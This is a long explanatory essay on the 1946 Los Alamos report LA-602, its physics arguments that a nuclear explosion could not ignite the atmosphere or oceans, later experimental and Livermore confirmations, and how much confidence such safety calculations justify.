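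The rapid fall comes from the Coulomb barrier. At 1 MeV, hardly any collisions are energetic enough to clear it, so the realistic version of the calculation gives very little fusion. At 10 MeV most of them clear it easily, and the two versions nearly agree. Beyond that point, the barrier hardly limits fusion. The cross section cannot rise above 2 barns, so production grows only as fast as the nuclei speed up, and the losses keep pace. Wiescher and Langanke describe the production curves in LA-602's graph as levelling off at high temperatures. This allowed the physicists to make a claim about every temperature, not only the ones they had calculated.

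A shock wave would compress the air but barely change the safety factor. Fusion, the heating of electrons and bremsstrahlung all depend on encounters between two particles, so compression speeds up all three by almost exactly the same proportion. Thin air at high altitude likewise slows all three together, so the safety factor barely changes there either.

The minimum safety factor of 1.6 is less thin than it sounds, because it already includes the report's exaggerated assumptions. For it to fall to 1, the average cross section would have to be 3.2 barns instead of 2, which would mean that nitrogen nuclei reacted at distances of about 10 femtometres, well beyond the 8 or so at which they touch. Every reaction would also have to produce magnesium and an alpha particle.

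### How much air would a bomb have to heat?

The physicists had so far assumed a temperature. They then asked whether a bomb could create the dangerous conditions, which depend on the volume of the hot region as well as its temperature. If the region is too small, the fast particles from fusion escape before sharing their energy, and the region loses far more energy than it would through bremsstrahlung alone.

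The alpha particle travels furthest and carries about 15 of the 17.7 MeV. In ordinary air it would stop within a few tens of centimetres, mostly by giving up energy to electrons. In air at 10 MeV the electrons move much faster than the alpha particle and hardly slow it down. LA-602 puts the distance at 57 metres, while a rough estimate from the electrical forces alone would be nearer 200 metres. Using the shorter distance also errs towards overstating the danger, because it means there is less air to heat.

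The bomb would therefore have to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. The energy needed can be worked out in three steps:

1. The sphere has a volume of about 780,000 cubic metres. At ordinary density it contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons.
2. A particle in a hot gas has an average energy of about one and a half times the temperature. At 10 MeV, the nuclei need 15 MeV each, or 6 × 10³² MeV in total. The electrons, at a little under 0.5 MeV, add about 2 × 10³² MeV, which makes roughly 8 × 10³² MeV altogether.
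3. Complete fission of one kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. Dividing the one by the other gives about 1.6 million kilograms. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, with slightly different rounding, got 1.5 million.

The air in the sphere weighs about a million kilograms, and the bomb would have to fission more than that weight of uranium. The Trinity explosion was equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT, which corresponds to the fission of slightly more than one kilogram, so it was too weak by a factor of more than a million.

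Even this assumes that all of the bomb's energy goes into heating the air to the required temperature. The physicists thought that at most 1% of it could, since a fission bomb gives off most of its energy as radiation. On that estimate, Trinity fell short by a factor of more than 100 million. Temperature is a further obstacle, which more fuel would not remove. The inside of a fission bomb is more than a thousand times cooler than 10 MeV, and a hot object does not normally heat its surroundings above its own temperature.

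A hydrogen bomb would waste less of its energy, because deuterium nuclei carry only one unit of charge and electrons passing them radiate weakly. Deuterium also releases about five times as much energy per kilogram as uranium. Heating the sphere would then take some 300,000 kilograms of deuterium, or nearly 2,000 cubic metres as a liquid. This may be the source of the figure in LA-602's abstract, quoted by Inside Science, for bombs with a volume "greater than 1,000 cubic meters".

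The physicists also considered a reaction that would need a much smaller sphere of heated air. If nitrogen turned into carbon and oxygen instead of magnesium and an alpha particle, there would be no far-travelling alpha particles. Carbon and oxygen nuclei carry more charge and stop sooner, so a sphere 7 metres in radius, with over 500 times less air, might be enough. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 2,800 kilograms of fissile material, equivalent to around 50 million tons of TNT, if no energy were lost.

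This is the weakest point of the argument from bomb size. Nobody in 1946 could build such a weapon, but it was less far-fetched than one that fissions 1.5 million kilograms of uranium. The other argument is stronger here, because the carbon-oxygen reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV. With 40% less energy produced and the same amount lost, the lowest safety factor rises from 1.6 to about 2.7. The reaction that releases more energy also needs the larger sphere, so neither reaction combines a high energy release with a small sphere.

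### Two arguments with different weak points

The claim that losses exceed gains rests on the cross section, the energy of each reaction, and the rates at which electrons gain and radiate energy. None of these depends on the bomb, so if the claim is right, no weapon of any size could start a reaction that spread in the way LA-602 describes. The claim that no available bomb could heat enough air rests on the energy of the bomb and the distance that fusion products travel. It would hold even if bremsstrahlung were weaker than expected, but it would fail if somebody built a big enough bomb.

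The second claim depends on the first in one respect, the choice of 10 MeV as the dangerous temperature. If the physicists had overestimated the losses, air might sustain a reaction at a lower temperature, and a bomb would need less energy to reach it. But even heating the same 57-metre sphere to 1 MeV would take the complete fission of roughly 270,000 kilograms of fissile material, so a moderate error in the first calculation would have weakened the second claim without overturning it.

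The safety factor of 1.6 is for air at 10 MeV. Heating air to that temperature takes about 20 MeV per nucleus, including the nucleus's share of the electrons, but turning all the nitrogen into magnesium and helium releases only 17.7 MeV for every two nuclei, or about 9 MeV each. Burning air therefore could not heat the next layer to 10 MeV even if no energy were lost. A bomb would have to supply that temperature, and the reaction would cool as it moved away from the bomb. At about 3 MeV, which a reaction could conceivably maintain by itself, the realistic version of the calculation gives a safety factor of about 7.

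### Why a larger fire would do worse

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that burning air would burn less well as the fire grew, because of inverse Compton scattering, in which a fast electron hits a particle of light and passes some of its energy to it. Ordinary fires burn better when they are bigger, because a large fire has less surface for its volume and so loses a smaller share of its heat.

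X-rays from bremsstrahlung travel some 40 metres or more between collisions with electrons at ordinary air density, so most of them leave a small region of hot air without hitting anything. In a region much larger than that distance, they hit hot electrons several times on their way out, and the weaker X-rays gain energy at each collision. An X-ray that starts with much less energy than the electrons can leave a single collision with more than ten times its original energy. The collisions cool the electrons, which then draw more energy from the nuclei and pass that to the radiation too.

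This loss adds to bremsstrahlung and grows with the size of the fire. An expanding shell of burning air soon becomes so large that any small piece of it looks flat, and from then on the physicists treated it as a flat wave moving through the air. Radiation inside the wave wanders at random, so the number of collisions grows roughly as the square of the thickness of the layer it has to cross. They estimated that this loss would become important after the wave had travelled on the order of a hundred metres. That distance is tiny compared with the depth of the atmosphere, so even if their figures were somewhat off, the reaction would have plenty of room to die out before it went far.

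Compton scattering is therefore a separate safeguard for the one case that the argument from bomb size cannot cover, a future weapon powerful enough to heat the whole sphere. Two recent accounts of LA-602 obscure this by leaving out different parts of the abstract. Wiescher and Langanke end their quotation at the statement that dangerous temperatures would require bombs much larger than those under consideration, and they conclude that a potential danger remained for more powerful weapons. They omit the next sentence, in which the physicists wrote that Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with such bombs, so the report seems more alarming than its abstract was. Inside Science includes that sentence but omits the one about the safety factor falling to 1.6, so its readers won't learn that anything in the report was disquieting.

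Wiescher and Langanke's caption for the report's main graph labels the radiation-loss curve as Compton scattering, but the curve shows bremsstrahlung alone. The safety factor of 1.6 comes from that curve, so it doesn't include any energy loss from Compton scattering.

The physicists mentioned several other effects that might leave less of a bomb's energy available for a reaction, but left them out of the calculation because they were uncertain. Expansion is an obvious example. A 57-metre ball of air at 10 MeV would fly apart in about 5 millionths of a second, slightly less than the time an average nucleus would take to react once. Leaving out doubtful losses followed the same policy of exaggeration as counting doubtful sources of energy at their largest plausible values.

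### The doubts at the end of the report

The abstract of LA-602 ends on the word "impossible", but the body ends more cautiously. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that their arguments made it "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spreading was even less likely. They then listed reasons not to treat the matter as closed.

One remaining doubt concerned the kind of fire the 1946 report had analysed. The report showed that a simple flat wave of burning air would eventually go out, but acknowledged a "distant possibility" that some less simple mode of burning could keep itself going. It did not describe what that mode might look like. One can allow for uncertainty about the cross section by choosing a value that is surely too large, but that method does not work for a process nobody has thought of, so the report was right to state this doubt separately.

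They also pointed out that a reaction could be disastrous without spreading around the planet. If one burned through a few hundred metres of air and then stopped, the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination might still be catastrophic worldwide. Complete fusion of the nitrogen within 300 metres would release as much energy as about 1.5 million megatons of TNT, or 75 million Trinity explosions. Compton scattering offers little protection against this smaller disaster, because it only becomes important at about the distance where the damage is already enormous. Protection has to come from bremsstrahlung and from the difficulty of heating enough air to begin with.

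The 1946 report's last reservation is that its argument is complex and lacks satisfactory experimental foundations, so it calls further work on the subject "highly desirable". Earlier, it describes temperatures near 10 MeV as hardly possible but still calls for better experimental knowledge of the cross section, because the narrowest margin depends on it.

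## Did later work confirm the conclusion?

Later work confirmed the conclusion. Physicists have since measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse and calculated what much larger bombs would do, and the results show a wider margin of safety than LA-602 did. The checking was slow, and much of it was secret. The public got a general argument in 1946, but nobody without clearance could read the nitrogen calculation until 1973, and a full analysis reached an open journal only in 1979.

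### The public argument of 1946

Bethe's article "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on March 15, 1946, five months before LA-602, reached the same answer with a different argument, based on temperature. A bomb's inert parts weigh many times more than its fissile material, and the explosion has to heat them too, so Bethe expected the surrounding air or water to reach only about a million degrees. He put the centres of ordinary stars at about 20 million degrees, and even there nuclear reactions are very slow. Protons need several million years to use up the carbon in the Sun, which is too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁴.

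Many scientists had written to ask Bethe why the sea could not burn if the stars could. He replied that a star, unlike a small patch of hot water, traps its radiation. Even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions in the water would replace at most one part in 10²⁶ of the lost energy.

Bethe also denied that he was extrapolating the theory too far. Laboratories had tested it at higher energies than those in the heated air, so he was extrapolating to lower energies, where he trusted the theory of tunnelling. The main danger was a resonance, an energy at which two nuclei react unusually readily. He said that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten short of what ignition required.

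An outside physicist could check most of this, but not the figure of a million degrees, which depended on a secret weapon design. Bethe also never mentioned the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, the reaction that LA-602 treated as the most dangerous. He did not need to, because at a million degrees that reaction would be far slower than the ones he did discuss. But his readers could not have learned that the stronger claim, that air would not burn at any temperature, depended on a reaction nobody had measured.

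Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, forwarded Percy Bridgman's letter to Groves two days before the article appeared. Bridgman doubted that even the best mind had "imagination enough" to foresee what might happen so far into new territory, though he did not claim to have found a mistake. He thought any argument for running the slightest risk of such a catastrophe would look weak to an outsider, and he feared a backlash against science if the public later learned that the assurances had rested on flimsy evidence.

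More accurate calculations can't answer Bridgman's first point, because a calculation covers only the processes somebody has thought of. Bethe conceded in his article that some scientists might see a remote chance of an error in the theory, but he considered nuclear war an immeasurably greater danger. LA-602 contains a similar concession in its mention of a "less simple mode of burning".

The letter does not seem to have changed the Navy's plans. The underwater test went ahead at Bikini Atoll on July 25, 1946, almost three weeks before the date on LA-602. If Bridgman did prompt that careful write-up, it came too late for the test that worried him.

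Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the tests, reassured the public with jokes. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes a speech in which Blandy promised that the bomb would not turn the sea to gas, blow a hole in its floor or "destroy gravity". He was right, but his tone was very close to the casual one that Bridgman had warned against. According to Wiescher, the sea was safe from the most obvious reaction, in which a proton joins an oxygen nucleus, because that reaction releases little energy and hardly ever happens.

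### Measuring how nitrogen fuses

LA-602 had called for experiments, which became more urgent when President Truman announced on January 31, 1950 that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. That autumn, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, assigned Alexander Zucker, a physicist who had just finished his doctorate, to produce nitrogen atoms with three electrons missing. The maximum energy a cyclotron (a circular particle accelerator) can give an atom rises with the square of the atom's charge, so removing three electrons instead of one allows nine times as much energy. Zucker needed that energy to push nitrogen nuclei over the Coulomb barrier.

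He had a working source by November, according to his recollections in Y-12's history column. He then built a 63-inch cyclotron inside a magnet system left over from wartime uranium separation. According to a second Y-12 column, he and Harry Reynolds measured the cross section and found it too small for ignition to be a credible threat.

The sources differ on how much Zucker knew. Wiescher and Langanke report his remark that, for security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters why the data mattered. The Y-12 column suggests he knew he was determining whether a hydrogen bomb would destroy the atmosphere. Both accounts come from Zucker, and they are compatible if he guessed the purpose or learned it later. An experimenter who doesn't know what a measurement is for has little reason to bias it towards a reassuring answer, but also can't point out that the theorists need a different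 measurement.

A smaller disagreement concerns the result. Wiescher writes in his conference paper that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimate of the fusion rate, but in their article he and Langanke write that the measured rate was lower than Teller had assumed. Teller and his colleagues had meant their cross section as an upper limit, and the measured value did not exceed it.

It is also unclear whether the answer arrived before the United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device on November 1, 1952. Wiescher says that the cyclotron began operating that year.

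Some of the work soon became public. Reynolds, Scott and Zucker (1953), in *Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions*, bombarded several materials with nitrogen for up to half an hour and identified the resulting radioactive nuclei with a Geiger counter. Their results included nitrogen on nitrogen, the reaction relevant to atmospheric ignition, so an alert outsider could have found it. But they reported yields relative to those from a carbon target, not a total cross section that could be compared with LA-602's 2 barns. Their nitrogen target, tantalum nitride, also contained carbon and oxygen impurities.

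Physicists seem to have had experimental support for the energy losses before they had it for the gains. According to Wiescher, a particle accelerator at the University of Notre Dame ran secretly during the war, and experiments there on electrons and radiation supported Compton's estimates of how a fireball would cool. The specific results were classified at the time, and Wiescher relies partly on what the experimenters published later.

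Open measurements good enough to test LA-602 came in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Measurement of fusion cross sections for 14N + 14N*, Switkowski, Stokstad and Wieland (1976) studied collisions from the Coulomb barrier down to about 4.6 MeV. They counted gamma rays from the new nuclei and used a model of how those nuclei decay to work out the total fusion. They found no resonances, and a simple tunnelling model reproduced the data. Carbon and oxygen nuclei, which they measured for comparison, do show resonance-like structure when they fuse, so nitrogen might have done so too.

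In *Reaction Cross-Sections for N-14 + N-14* (1982), DeYoung and Kolata covered collision energies from 7 to 25 MeV. This range includes many of the collisions that would matter at the temperature where LA-602's safety margin was smallest. The cross section levelled off at a lower value than they had expected from similar nuclei, and it fluctuated by only 1% or 2%.

Two of the 1946 assumptions turned out to be too pessimistic. The real cross section peaks at roughly 1 barn, not the assumed 2, and this correction alone would raise the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 3. LA-602 also used too high an energy release, 17.7 MeV for every reaction. DeYoung and Kolata tracked eleven product nuclei, and most of these nuclei come from reactions that release less energy.

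Nobody has measured nitrogen fusion at the far lower energies found in the air around an exploding bomb, where it is too rare to detect. For those energies physicists still rely on the theory of tunnelling, as Bethe did, but measurements of the same reaction at higher energies now support the theory.

### Dudley's warning and Livermore's calculations

H. C. Dudley's article "The Ultimate Catastrophe" appeared in the *Bulletin* in November 1975. According to Inside Science, he warned of an accidental chain reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans and melt the planet to its core. He took his probability of three in a million from Pearl Buck's magazine article rather than from any new physics. But his main request, that somebody redo the calculations on a modern computer, was reasonable.

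Dudley could have read LA-602 by then. Batzel (1975) reports in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* that it was declassified on February 2, 1973. He wrote this letter in December 1975, so Wiescher and Langanke's declassification date of 1979 must be wrong.

The public replies were dismissive. The physicist Frank von Hippel's letter to the *Bulletin* was titled "Taxes Credulity". Bethe wrote that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. Horgan quotes him as saying that there were already many excellent reasons to oppose nuclear war without adding this one.

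The more useful reply was not meant for the public. Roger Batzel directed the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, the country's second nuclear weapons laboratory, and an official at the federal energy agency had asked him about Dudley's article. Batzel's letter, which he intended for internal or limited distribution, reported that Livermore had run the kind of calculation Dudley wanted:

- For the air, the Livermore physicists simulated a 375-megaton explosion, more than seven times the size of the largest bomb ever tested. They made the nitrogen cross section five times the geometric size of the nuclei above the Coulomb barrier, and kept it at 1 barn down to 5,000 electron-volts, as if the barrier hardly existed. The fusion soon stopped, after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion.
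- For the sea, they simulated 500 megatons in water with more than 100 times the real amount of deuterium. Fusion after the initial flash added 0.006%. Deuterium nuclei react in pairs, so in real seawater the figure would be about 20,000 times smaller. The reaction failed to spread even in pure heavy water, in which all the hydrogen is deuterium.

Batzel also addressed a possible example of LA-602's "less simple mode of burning". The physicist J. R. McNally had suggested a chain reaction in which one alpha particle turns nitrogen into oxygen-17 and a proton, and another turns the oxygen-17 into neon and a neutron. Batzel answered that these reactions' cross sections never exceed a quarter of a barn, less than a tenth of what a chain would need, and that competing reactions would absorb the particles.

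LA-602 averaged over the normal spread of speeds in a hot gas. The Livermore physicists also tried calculations without assuming that spread and found no runaway reaction. This doesn't fully answer Bridgman, since nobody can prove that a list of possible processes is complete, but it removes the most obvious candidates.

Batzel's laboratory designed hydrogen bombs, and he plainly had little patience with Dudley, so his assurance alone would be weak evidence. His inputs are more persuasive because he exaggerated them far beyond anything measured. Bethe, who was not enthusiastic about the arms race, had also reached the same conclusion.

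### What it would take to burn an ocean

The Livermore work was published openly in July 1979 as *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (Weaver and Wood, 1979). Weaver and Wood asked what a layer of fluid around a planet or star would need for a nuclear detonation to travel through it indefinitely, rather than starting, as was usual, with a particular bomb. They distinguished two kinds of detonation, which fail in air for different reasons.

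In the first kind, the burning matter and the radiation inside it have similar temperatures. Each cubic metre of fuel must then hold enough energy to heat both to a temperature at which the nuclei react. Air is too thin, because radiation would take nearly all the energy, as LA-602 had argued and Batzel confirmed. Denser fuels burn this way more easily because they hold more energy per cubic metre, while the radiation in that volume needs the same energy to reach a given temperature.

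In the second kind, the matter is much hotter than the radiation. The reaction must then supply energy faster than the electrons radiate it away, which was the test LA-602 applied. Batzel thought air would fail this test at any plausible temperature, even if nitrogen were many times as reactive as a deuterium-tritium mixture, the most reactive fusion fuel known.

A detonation also needs a trigger that heats a large enough region to start it. Weaver and Wood also considered fusion chains like those McNally had proposed, and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a spreading detonation "under any circumstances".

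In real seawater, about one hydrogen atom in 6,000 is deuterium. Weaver and Wood found that if the proportion were 20 times higher, or one in 300, an explosion of 20 million megatons could ignite the ocean. That is about 400,000 times the energy of the largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba of 1961, which released about 50 megatons. Weaver and Wood called such an energy release "fantastic".

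The extra deuterium gives each tonne of water twenty times as much fuel and makes deuterium nuclei collide 400 times as often. In real seawater, even fusing all the deuterium would heat the water to little more than a million degrees, a temperature at which deuterium barely reacts.

The imaginary ocean shows that their method could give an alarming answer. A calculation that returns "safe" for every input might be unable to detect danger. This one returned "dangerous" for an ocean quite like ours, so readers can see how far the real ocean is from burning.

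Weaver and Wood were not very independent of the original physicists, since both worked at Livermore, which Teller had helped to found, and Wood was Teller's protégé. But their paper let other physicists check the whole argument in a journal, 37 years after the Berkeley meeting and 34 years after Trinity. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the air, so the open confirmation came too late to inform any of their atmospheric tests.

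### Why survival is weak evidence

Each atmospheric nuclear test also tested whether the bomb would ignite the air. Wiescher and Langanke write that after the Tsar Bomba it was experimentally clear that no bomb had reached the conditions for ignition. This is about as good as confirmation gets for weapons of that size or smaller, but it is weaker evidence about larger ones. Wiescher remarked in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024) that the limits were "luckily never tested".

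The same tests provide very little evidence about whether the physicists' confidence was justified. Suppose, with invented figures, that before Trinity one physicist put the chance of ignition at one in a million and another put it at one in ten. Both would expect the world to survive, the second with 90% confidence. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should be only about 53% confident in the first after the world survived.

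Later tests hardly help to distinguish between the two physicists. Whether a 20-kiloton bomb can ignite the air is a fact of physics that is the same in every test, so both would expect the second such test to be safe once they had seen the first. Tests of larger bombs are new trials, but they address a different question from the one Oppenheimer's group faced in 1945.

A failed test would also have left nobody to record it. If many planets each ran a test with a one-in-ten chance of destroying the planet, historians on every surviving planet would find a perfect safety record, just as they would if the chance were one in a million. People disagree about how much this should weaken the evidence from survival, but it doesn't strengthen it.

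Stars provide evidence without this problem, because astronomers would survive to observe a star burning its nitrogen violently. Batzel pointed out that stars contain nitrogen at high temperatures for billions of years and show no sign of unusually large cross sections. Bethe had made a similar argument in 1946, but he treated it as supplementary because estimates of the temperatures inside stars depend on theory.

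Neutrons from the bomb tests turned some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, which spread through living things. Wiescher told Advanced Science News that the physicists had overlooked this. LA-602 was right about ignition, but it considered neutrons striking nitrogen only as a possible source of energy for the fire, not for other effects on the atmosphere.

Laboratory measurements test the physicists' reasoning better than the world's survival does, because they could have exposed an error without a disaster. If the cross section had turned out to be 4 barns instead of about 1, LA-602's lowest safety factor would have fallen to 0.8, and its claim that losses exceed gains at every temperature would have been false. Trinity would still not have ignited the air, because it was far too small and too cool, so the world's survival would not have revealed the error.

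## How much confidence did the calculation justify, and was it enough to go ahead?

The physicists had good reason to be almost certain that the air would not ignite, because several parts of their reasoning would have had to be wrong at once. They could not put a reliable number on the remaining doubt, which came mostly from the chance that they had made a mistake. Whether near-certainty justified the test is a separate question, and very few people had a say in it.

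### The chance that the argument is wrong

When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they take for granted that their own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a standard formula to show what this leaves out:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster, A means that the safety argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". The experts report P(X | A), the risk if their argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), which also accounts for the possibility that the argument contains a false premise, a flawed model or an arithmetic error.

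The first row of the table is Ord and colleagues' own example. The second row changes only the stated risk.

| Stated risk | Chance that the argument fails | Chance of disaster if it fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 9.99% |

In the first row, argument failure makes the overall risk a thousand times larger than the stated one. In the second row it hardly matters, since the overall risk would rise only to about 10.09% even if a failed argument made disaster certain. Argument failure accounts for most of the overall risk when the chance that the argument fails, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does, is greater than the stated risk. It therefore matters most for calculations that give the lowest risks.

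If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, a mistake could mean that the true risk is much higher, but the true risk can't be lower by more than one in a billion. For a moderate risk, a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high as too low.

Ord and colleagues think one in 1,000 may be an optimistic guess for how often a careful argument fails. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff, who also have strong reasons to get their sums right, make errors in about 1% or 2% of drug doses. These figures come from medicine, and physicists may well make fewer errors, but probably not a million times fewer.

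This is why extremely small stated risks deserve suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. That may be a correct deduction from the physics, but people make mistakes too often for anyone to be that confident in it.

### Bethe's reply

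Bethe rejected the idea of assigning ignition a probability. In his 1976 answer to Dudley, which Inside Science quotes, he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities". He still held this view in April 2000, at 93, when the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked him about it through a colleague. Kent (2003) reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Bethe called LA-602 definitive and said it gave no basis for any meaningful statement about probabilities, because no plausible process could produce the conditions for ignition.

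Bethe was right in one sense. The air either can ignite or it can't, and a bomb test is not a roll of the dice. But people can be more or less sure of a fact that is already fixed, and someone deciding whether to risk the planet needs to know how sure to be. In the terms of the formula, "impossible" means only that P(X | A) is zero. The second half of the formula is still there, and the overall risk becomes

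P(X) = P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Bethe did not quite keep to his own rule, because in the same exchange he called a published estimate of the risk, three in a million, "far, far too large".

### How likely was a fatal mistake?

The chance of a mistake in the wartime argument was not small, since the physicists probably assumed, wrongly, that electrons would be as hot as nuclei. This assumption seems to lie behind Hawkins's factor of 60. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. The assumption was a modelling error, because the physicists knew how electrons radiate but oversimplified their model of the hot air.

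The mistake was also harmless, which shows why the two chances in the formula need separate estimates. A mistake could have caused a disaster only if it hid a danger and was big enough to overcome every other obstacle to ignition. Those obstacles were large, because the bomb was far too cool and far too small to ignite the atmosphere.

The arguments also had different weak points. Bethe's 1942 estimate relied on the Coulomb barrier and ignored the energy that hot air loses, while the most pessimistic version of LA-602 ignored the barrier and relied on the losses. A mistake about tunnelling would therefore have ruined only the first argument, and a mistake about radiation only the second. Ord and colleagues accept that independent arguments reduce the danger from a flaw in any one of them, and they praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using several.

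Even independent arguments add only limited confidence, though, because a single blind spot could defeat them all. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two arguments has a 1% chance of being wrong. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. Now add a one-in-1,000 chance of a blind spot that would defeat both, such as a way of burning that nobody had imagined. The chance that both fail rises to about one in 900, nearly all of it from the blind spot. A third or fourth argument from the same group would barely reduce that chance.

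Exaggerating the inputs, as LA-602 did, doesn't protect against an oversight either. Ord and colleagues warn that such conservative assumptions are not enough, because the theory or the model may itself be wrong.

If that one-in-900 failure would have led to ignition once in 1,000 times, the overall risk would be about one in a million. Someone who thought an undiscovered process was much less likely than that to cause ignition could reasonably arrive at one in a billion. Nobody could have measured either number. The physicists had ruled out every danger they could describe by a wide margin, but they still had to judge how likely it was that they had missed one.

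### The example of Castle Bravo

Ord is less comfortable than this because of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test the United States conducted at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954. The bomb released 15 megatons. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, and Wellerstein (2014), in *Castle Bravo at 60*, gives it as 6.

The mistake concerned lithium, the bomb's main fuel, which comes in two forms. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the reaction produces tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers at Los Alamos counted on this reaction and treated the other form, lithium-7, as inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion broke up lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium, and by Ord's account the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

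Ord points out that the designers of 1954 spent much longer on this calculation than their predecessors had spent on atmospheric ignition, and knew more about fusion. He thinks the world was entitled to demand that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation be below 1%. Since such an error happened later in a fairly similar situation, he doubts that the physicists managed the risk successfully.

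Castle Bravo shows that able weapons physicists could overlook an important reaction. But the comparison has a serious weakness, because the figure of 5 or 6 megatons was the designers' best guess, not their upper limit. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, an official history, report that the scientists running the test had also asked the designers for a maximum to use in safety planning. The designers sent it on February 18, eleven days before the explosion. They thought a yield of 15 megatons was possible, though they did not expect it.

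William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, was more cautious still. He had already told planners to base the distances for aircraft on a maximum above 15 megatons, and Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved lives. (They wrote as employees of Los Alamos and a Defense Department agency, so they had some reason to defend the test, but the telegram is a dated record from before it.)

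LA-602 tried to find a limit, so it is better compared with the Bravo designers' maximum estimate, which the actual yield did not exceed, than with their best guess. The designers' error was to treat a reactive nucleus as inert. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also guarded against that kind of error in LA-602 by assuming that nitrogen was as reactive as it could plausibly be.

The size of the error is a better point for Ord. Bravo released 2.5 to 3 times as much energy as predicted. If LA-602 had underestimated the energy from fusion by the same factor, the lowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to about 0.6. An error like Bravo's could therefore have invalidated one of the arguments, but not all of them.

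One famous failure is also weak evidence of how often such calculations fail. Ivy Mike, the first full-scale hydrogen device, was tested in 1952 with a predicted yield of 10 megatons and produced 10.4. Judged by that test alone, the same laboratory could look remarkably reliable.

Castle Bravo's fallout is more troubling than its yield. It exposed about 665 people on nearby islands to excessive radiation and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. Wellerstein attributes the disaster to the unexpected yield and a change in the wind. Kunkle and Ristvet dispute both explanations, arguing that the error in the wind forecast was within the normal range and that the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield. As evidence for the second point, they cite a later 7-megaton explosion that produced a cloud almost as large.

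On their account, the planners' real mistake was about fallout. Ivy Mike had seemed to leave surprisingly little of it, which, along with a tight budget, encouraged them to believe they could test at Bikini without evacuating the neighbouring atolls. But Wellerstein explains that the wind had carried most of Mike's fallout north over the open sea. The monitors had mapped only the small part that drifted south, and the planners took the lack of other measurements as a sign that there was little danger.

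This is a closer parallel to the remaining doubt about atmospheric ignition. The scientists knew the yield was uncertain and set a sensible upper limit on it, but the harm came from an assumption they had examined much less carefully.

### Three in a million

The only figure for an acceptable risk of ignition comes from Pearl Buck's article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on March 8, 1959. Inside Science quotes Buck as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the Earth had been above about three in a million. She added that the calculated figure was "slightly less", so the project continued.

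Her account combines the claim that Compton had a threshold, which he could have chosen without doing any physics, with the claim that somebody calculated the actual probability and got a result just under that threshold.

The second claim is almost certainly false. Kent notes that LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk and no results from which anyone could derive one. The known calculations compare rates of energy, and a safety factor of 1.6 or 60 cannot be converted into a probability. It would also be an odd coincidence for the answer to be so close to the threshold. Bethe wrote in 1976 that there had never been such a probability, and in his message to Kent he suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

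The first claim is harder to settle. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because it overlaps with Compton's memoir. The sentence about three in a million is Buck's paraphrase, not a quotation. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Compton's remark about Nazi slavery, which sounds like a refusal to take any chance.

However, Compton never corrected the article. Kent argues that he would surely have wanted to defend himself against the charge that he had gambled with humanity's future, and infers that he did say something like it. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reaches the same conclusion and notes that Compton was still giving lectures in the month before his death in 1962. His silence is only modest evidence, because the article caused no controversy at the time and he may have seen no need to respond. The most likely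 explanation is that Compton mentioned a number to convey how small the risk would have to be, and that either he or Buck later described it as the result of a calculation.

The figure has continued to change since. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, nearly all of which would have involved no deaths, while the few others would have killed everyone.

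Compared with the war's death toll, 7,000 expected deaths may not seem many. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people in six years, or about 7,000 every six hours. If the bomb had a good chance of shortening the war by even one day, a simple count of expected deaths would favour the test.

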